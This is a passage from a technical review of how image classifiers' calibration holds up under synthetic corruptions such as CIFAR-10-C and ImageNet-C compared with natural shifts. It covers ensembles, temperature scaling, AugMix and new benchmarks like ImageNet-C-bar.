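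Even the corrected log-likelihood doesn't isolate calibration. Ashukha and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95 at the best temperature, and above 0.86 without temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues therefore fit a straight line that predicts each model's NLL or Brier score from its classification error, and plot how far each model lies from the line. This shows which models have better probabilities than expected from their accuracy alone.

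Plotting ECE against accuracy is a simpler option. Minderer and colleagues found that switching between versions of ECE often changed how models ranked on ECE alone, but rarely changed which models no other model beat on both ECE and accuracy. The plot makes the constant classifier's 10% accuracy obvious. It doesn't reveal Chidambaram and Ge's trick, which would look like a clear improvement over temperature scaling, so a proper scoring rule should be reported alongside it.

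### Counting the cost of errors and abstentions

A more practical comparison measures the harm from a model's mistakes when its user can reject an answer and, for instance, refer the case to a doctor. Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of models in which one was more accurate and the other better calibrated, on ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. In one pair, the larger model's error rate was 8 points lower and the smaller model's ECE was 0.9 points lower. Using the larger model led to less harm unless the user rejected more than about 70% of the answers. In another pair, both differences were 3 points, and the more accurate model still led to less harm in most settings.

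These results probably understate the value of calibration. The comparison fixes the share of answers the user rejects, so it depends on the order of the confidences, not their level. If every confidence were 20 points too high, the user would still reject the same answers. Ashukha and colleagues recommend curves of accuracy against the share of rejected answers because these curves are less sensitive to temperature.

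Calibration matters more when the user relies on the stated confidence to decide whether to accept an answer. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for declining. Accepting an answer makes sense if its expected penalty is below 1, which requires confidence above 90%. The table applies this rule to three invented classifiers on foggy pictures.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Answers accepted | Average cost |
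|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence on every picture | 70% | 25% | All | 3.0 |
| 10% for each of ten classes | 10% | 0 | None | 1.0 |
| 98% confidence on half, 42% on the rest, calibrated | 70% | 0 | Half | 0.6 |

The overconfident classifier causes three times the loss of the uninformative one, despite being right seven times as often. Lowering its confidence to 70% would make the user decline every answer and reduce the loss to 1. The loss would fall below 1 only if the classifier's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as the third classifier's does.

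## Do results on synthetic corruptions carry over to other shifts?

Results on synthetic corruptions partly carry over to other shifts. Ensembles also help when the scanner, location or population changes, but some methods that did best on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C have no clear advantage under these shifts. A network can also be much more overconfident under another kind of shift than on corrupted images that reduce its accuracy by the same amount.

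### Eight tasks with real shifts

For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Mélanie Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts.

| Task | Classes | What differs in the shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30, photographs in broad categories | 17 and 30 | Subtypes within each category |
| DomainNet, pictures of objects | 345 | Drawings and paintings instead of photographs, class frequencies |
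| iWildCam, animals in camera traps | 182 | Location, class frequencies |
| CameLyon, tissue samples | 2 | Hospital, staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, disease frequency |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | Scanner, patients, disease frequency |
| Mammograms | 4 | Scanner |

The study trained six network designs from random weights and fine-tuned four or five foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) for each task. It did this with each of five training methods, including label smoothing, and then tried ten ways of correcting the finished networks' probabilities.

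Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated on shifted images than their individual members, whichever correction the researchers applied. The researchers drew the members at random from the trained networks, so an ensemble could mix designs, whereas the 2019 study combined ten networks of the same design. The advantage of ensembles over single networks therefore extends beyond synthetic corruptions.

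Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images than fitting one to the averaged prediction, but the latter gave a lower ECE on clean images in five of the eight tasks. Averaging can make predictions slightly underconfident, which probably offsets some of the overconfidence under shift.

The results are less favourable to two methods designed for shift. Energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon introduced in 2024, had the best published results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. It sets a separate temperature for each image based on the overall size of the logits. Fitting it requires some images unrelated to the task, and Kim and Kwon used photographs of textures.

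Roschewitz and colleagues also fitted the older corrections with the same texture photographs, labelling each photograph with equal probability for every class. The differences between the corrections were then no longer statistically significant, and plain temperature scaling with textures gave the most consistent results. Much of the newer method's advantage on natural shifts therefore comes from the texture photographs.

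Density-aware calibration, the other method, adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's internal features lie from those of familiar images. It helped substantially on the mammograms, made some corrections worse on the tissue samples, and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays.

Adding textures improved calibration on shifted images but often worsened it on clean ones. With temperature scaling, this happens because the target for texture photographs is equal probabilities for all classes. Including them raises the fitted temperature, which then applies to every image.

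Suppose a two-class network is 90% confident and 90% accurate on clean images, but 80% confident and 65% accurate on images from a new hospital. Dividing its logits by a further 1.33 lowers its confidence to 84% on clean images and 74% at the new hospital. This reduces its overconfidence at the new hospital from 15 points to 9, but makes it underconfident by 6 points on clean images.

For ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration on both clean and shifted images, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the confidence enough.

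When the researchers left the probabilities uncorrected, label smoothing combined with a penalty on very certain predictions gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Once they corrected the probabilities, no special training method consistently beat ordinary training. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

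The study doesn't include a corruption benchmark, so it can't show how similarly the same networks would rank on both kinds of shift. Several of its tasks also change the class frequencies, whereas corruption benchmarks change only the images.

### Equal accuracy loss, unequal loss of confidence

ECE on foggy pictures is hard to compare with ECE on data from a new hospital because ECE depends on accuracy, which the two shifts may reduce by different amounts. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) avoid this problem in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* by making the accuracy losses equal.

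Shift can also occur when a network that sorts pictures into broad categories is tested on subtypes that were missing from training. For example, it might learn "bird" from some species and be tested on others. The new pictures are sharp and ordinary, and the correct answer is still one of the known categories. On ImageNet-25, which has 25 broad categories, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones. Its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%, and its ECE rose from 2.5% to 21.7%.

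To compare this with corruption, they proceed as follows:

1. Measure how much accuracy the network loses on the new subtypes.
2. Apply all 15 main corruption types, at all five intensities, to the test pictures of familiar subtypes, and record accuracy and average confidence each time.
3. For each corruption type, interpolate between intensities to find the confidence loss at which the accuracy loss equals that of step 1.
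4. Average these confidence losses over the corruption types.

For example, suppose accuracy falls by 30 points on the new subtypes. If fog lowers accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 10 points at intensity 3, and lowers accuracy by 40 points and confidence by 22 points at intensity 4, the matching point is halfway between the two intensities, which gives a confidence loss of 16 points. The method leaves out a corruption type if the required accuracy loss is outside the range its five intensities produce.

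| Dataset | Corruption types used | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to new subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| **Mean** | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

A corruption test can therefore understate how overconfident a network will be under other shifts. On ImageNet-25, accuracy falls by about 30 points under both corruption and subtype shift. Confidence falls less, so overconfidence rises by about 12 points under corruption, which is only about 60% of the 19- or 20-point rise under subtype shift.

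A likely reason is that noise and blur weaken the evidence for every class, so the logits move closer together, but a sharp picture of an unfamiliar animal can still contain strong evidence for the wrong class. The network had seen only three subtypes of big cat in training, and its accuracy on big cats fell from 96.0% on familiar subtypes to 5.3% on new ones, where its ECE was 80.6%. For dogs, with 117 subtypes in training, the ECE on new subtypes was 2.2%.

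Temperature scaling fitted on familiar subtypes cut the ECE on new ImageNet-25 subtypes only from 21.7% to 17.8%. Across the datasets, the best temperature was about 2 to 3 for new subtypes and 1.2 to 1.7 for familiar ones. Using the higher temperature for both would raise the ECE on familiar subtypes to about 10%.

The contrast between corruption and subtype shift depends heavily on pretraining. All the figures above are for networks trained from random weights, whose confidence fell by 0.76 points per point of accuracy lost to corruption and 0.37 per point lost to new subtypes. With a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, the two ratios were almost the same, at 0.56 and 0.52. (The 0.76 doesn't match the table, where a fall of 18.6 points for an accuracy loss of about 30 gives roughly 0.6, so Su and colleagues may have calculated it differently.) Many people now start from pretrained networks,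 so they may see a smaller gap than the one between 17.3 and 9.9.

The corruption comparison also covers only one architecture, with one training run per dataset. The 17.3 figure is an average over corruption types, so some types may lower confidence no more than new subtypes do.

### Training images that resemble the test corruptions

A method can also do well on a corruption benchmark because its training images happen to look like the test images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a popular way of altering training images, makes three versions of a picture, applying one to three random operations such as rotation in sequence to each, and blends them with one another and with the original. The training loss also penalises the network for giving the original and its blends different probabilities.

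On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the classification error from 28.4% to 12.4% and also lowered the calibration error. It excludes every operation that overlaps with the benchmark, such as contrast and brightness changes, and uses no noise or blur, so it follows the rule against training on the test corruptions.

Removing identical operations may not be enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that blending shifted copies of an image produces an effect very similar to motion blur. In their experiment, networks trained on such blends did much better on motion blur than networks trained on clean images, although none was trained on motion blur itself. Training on blends of colour changes did not improve performance on it.

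To measure resemblance, they describe each alteration by the average change it makes to a network's internal features, then take the distance from a test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. They use the nearest because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

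Nine basic image operations gave 512 combinations for training networks. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between classification error and the distance from the training images to the corrupted images was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled their training images.

They then built a benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They made 30 new types, including warps, sparkles and checkerboard patterns, and kept the ten furthest from the old ones. They set the intensities so that an ordinarily trained network makes about as many errors on the new set as on the old. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any special training method performed.

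| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain on the new corruptions and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to part of each training image, so its augmentation closely resembles the benchmark's noise types. Five robust networks that don't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent rise in error on the new corruptions, so the new set isn't harder in general.

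These are classification errors, and Mintun and colleagues didn't measure calibration. When accuracy is inflated, ECE will usually be too low, but that is an inference from the general link between accuracy and ECE.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. They tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and on three datasets from WILDS, a collection of natural shifts: Camelyon17 (tissue samples from different hospitals), iWildCam (animal pictures from different camera traps) and FMoW (satellite images of different regions).

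| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary / AugMix | ECE, ordinary / AugMix | ECE after temperature scaling, ordinary / AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.1% / 82.5% | 23.5% / 11.0% | 17.2% / 8.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 86.8% / 71.0% | 12.2% / 17.0% | 6.2% / 8.2% |
| iWildCam | 77.5% / 49.1% | 15.0% / 22.2% | 3.6% / 3.4% |
| FMoW | 52.3% / 27.5% | 41.9% / 48.7% | 5.7% / 3.1% |

AugMix more than halves the ECE on CIFAR-10-C but raises it on all three natural sets, where it also loses between 16 and 28 points of accuracy. Mintun and colleagues found that dissimilar alterations usually do little harm to accuracy, so a loss of that size suggests that AugMix was badly set up for these tasks. It also lost almost ten points on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, where it should have helped. After temperature scaling, AugMix has the lower ECE on two of the three natural sets. These results show that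 a low ECE on CIFAR-10-C doesn't guarantee a low ECE elsewhere, but they are weak evidence that AugMix itself harms calibration.

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose also overlaps with the test corruptions. It removes fine detail from some of the training pictures by splitting them into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converting each block into frequencies and rounding these using scaled JPEG tables. This is the lossy step of JPEG compression, which is one of the 15 test corruptions, so the method's mean ECE of 9.0% on CIFAR-10-C would be more convincing with JPEG compression left out. But the overlap can't explain all of the method's success, because on iWildCam it reached an ECE of 2.6%, compared with 7.0% for the same loss function without the filtering and the accompanying change to the training updates.

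### Shifts worse than the worst corruption type

The 15 corruption types are only a sample, so another shift could produce a higher ECE than any of them. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to alter images in more damaging ways. Training rewards the network for making an image look as different as possible from the original while keeping an ensemble of classifiers in agreement about its class. The agreement requirement is meant to preserve the label, but it also favours images on which classifiers are confident.

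| Networks tested | Mean ECE over 15 types at intensity 5 | Highest ECE of any type | ECE on learned shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 12–18% | 23–34% | 50–56% |
| Four Vision Transformers, ImageNet | 9–11% | 13–19% | 23–29% |

On CIFAR-10, ECE under the learned shift is about three to four times the mean over corruption types and roughly twice that of the worst type. On ImageNet, the images also misled Vision Transformers, even though the ensemble that guided the training contained only small convolutional networks.

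These figures show that severe miscalibration is possible, but not how often it occurs. No camera produces the learned shift, and the training procedure searched for pictures that keep classifiers confident. Mukhoti and colleagues checked whether the labels still applied by looking at an ensemble's predictions, which broadly matched the original classes. If some pictures no longer show their original class, part of the measured error comes from wrong labels.

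A method could lower the mean over corruption types without improving on the learned shift, so a developer who expects someone to manipulate the images needs a separate test.

### Where corruptions and natural shifts agree

Other results in the same study support the corruption benchmark. The study ranks four Vision Transformers by ECE on ImageNet-C and on several sets of uncorrupted pictures, including ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings.

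| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C, mean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 2.4% | 9.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 15.0% |
| ViT-L/32 | 2.5% | 11.0% | 13.2% | 7.6% | 4.9% | 15.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.6% | 11.2% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.7% | 11.3% | 23.1% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 17.6% |

The networks rank in the same order on every set except ImageNet-V2, where the middle two swap places. Clean images also give that order, so the corruption test added no information about the ranking here. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because there are only four networks, they are closely related, and some are nearly tied.

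ECE values agree across datasets much less than rankings do. ViT-B/32 has a mean ECE of 11.3% on ImageNet-C at intensity 5, 7.7% on ImageNet-R and 23.1% on ImageNet-A, so its ImageNet-C result alone would not have been enough to predict the other two.

Zhang and colleagues also found agreement between CIFAR-10-C and the three WILDS sets they tested. On all four, label smoothing, Mixup (which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels) and two versions of focal loss (which gives easy examples less weight) had a lower ECE than ordinary training. Label smoothing lost this advantage on all four after temperature scaling on clean data. Someone testing only on corrupted pictures would therefore have drawn the right conclusions about label smoothing on the WILDS sets, both with and without temperature scaling.

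Corrupted images can also be useful for fitting a calibration correction. Salvador and colleagues report that temperatures they fitted on pixelated images also improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. Lowering a model's confidence helps correct overconfidence from many causes.

They also cite evidence that recomputing a network's batch-normalisation statistics on the test images improved accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C but reduced accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Corruption changes the typical brightness, contrast and texture of a whole test set, and recomputing the statistics can partly undo this. ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary new photographs, so it has less of this kind of change to correct.

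Two studies from 2020 came to opposite conclusions about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real images. Mintun and colleagues suggest that each study could be right for its own datasets, because results should carry over when a network represents the synthetic and real changes similarly. They didn't test this on real images. If they are right, blur and noise benchmarks should be a good guide to how a model handles photos taken with a cheap camera in poor light, but a poor guide to how it handles species missing from its training data.

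### What synthetic images offer

Images from real shifts are expensive to label, and some of the test sets are small. One of the mammography scanners in Roschewitz and colleagues' study supplied only 498 images. With that many images and 15 equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy would have an ECE of about 5.6% by chance alone. Corrupted images need no new labels, so large test sets are cheap to make.

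Natural shifts also tend to change several things at once. Between one collection of chest X-rays and another, the scanner, the patients and the share of sick people all change, so you can't tell from a classifier's higher ECE which of them is responsible. Corrupted copies of a test set avoid this problem because they differ from the original only in the corruption.

Natural shifts with graded intensity are even harder to find. Data from different hospitals, for example, doesn't fall into five levels of increasing difference from the training data. Su and colleagues could match accuracy losses only because they could adjust the strength of their corruptions, so even their evidence about the limits of corruption tests relies on synthetic images.

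The survey by Wang and colleagues lists some newer synthetic sets designed to be closer to real conditions while keeping these advantages. ImageNet-3DCC uses a scene's three-dimensional layout to add fog or blur. Continuously Changing Corruptions applies corruptions in pairs and varies their strengths, so its images are more like real photographs with several flaws.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions into validation and test sets, as researchers do with images. The four extra types in the original benchmark make a poor validation set because they closely resemble the main 15. A researcher who tunes a method on ImageNet-C could report the final ECE on ImageNet-C-bar, where similarity to the tuning corruptions is less likely to improve the score.
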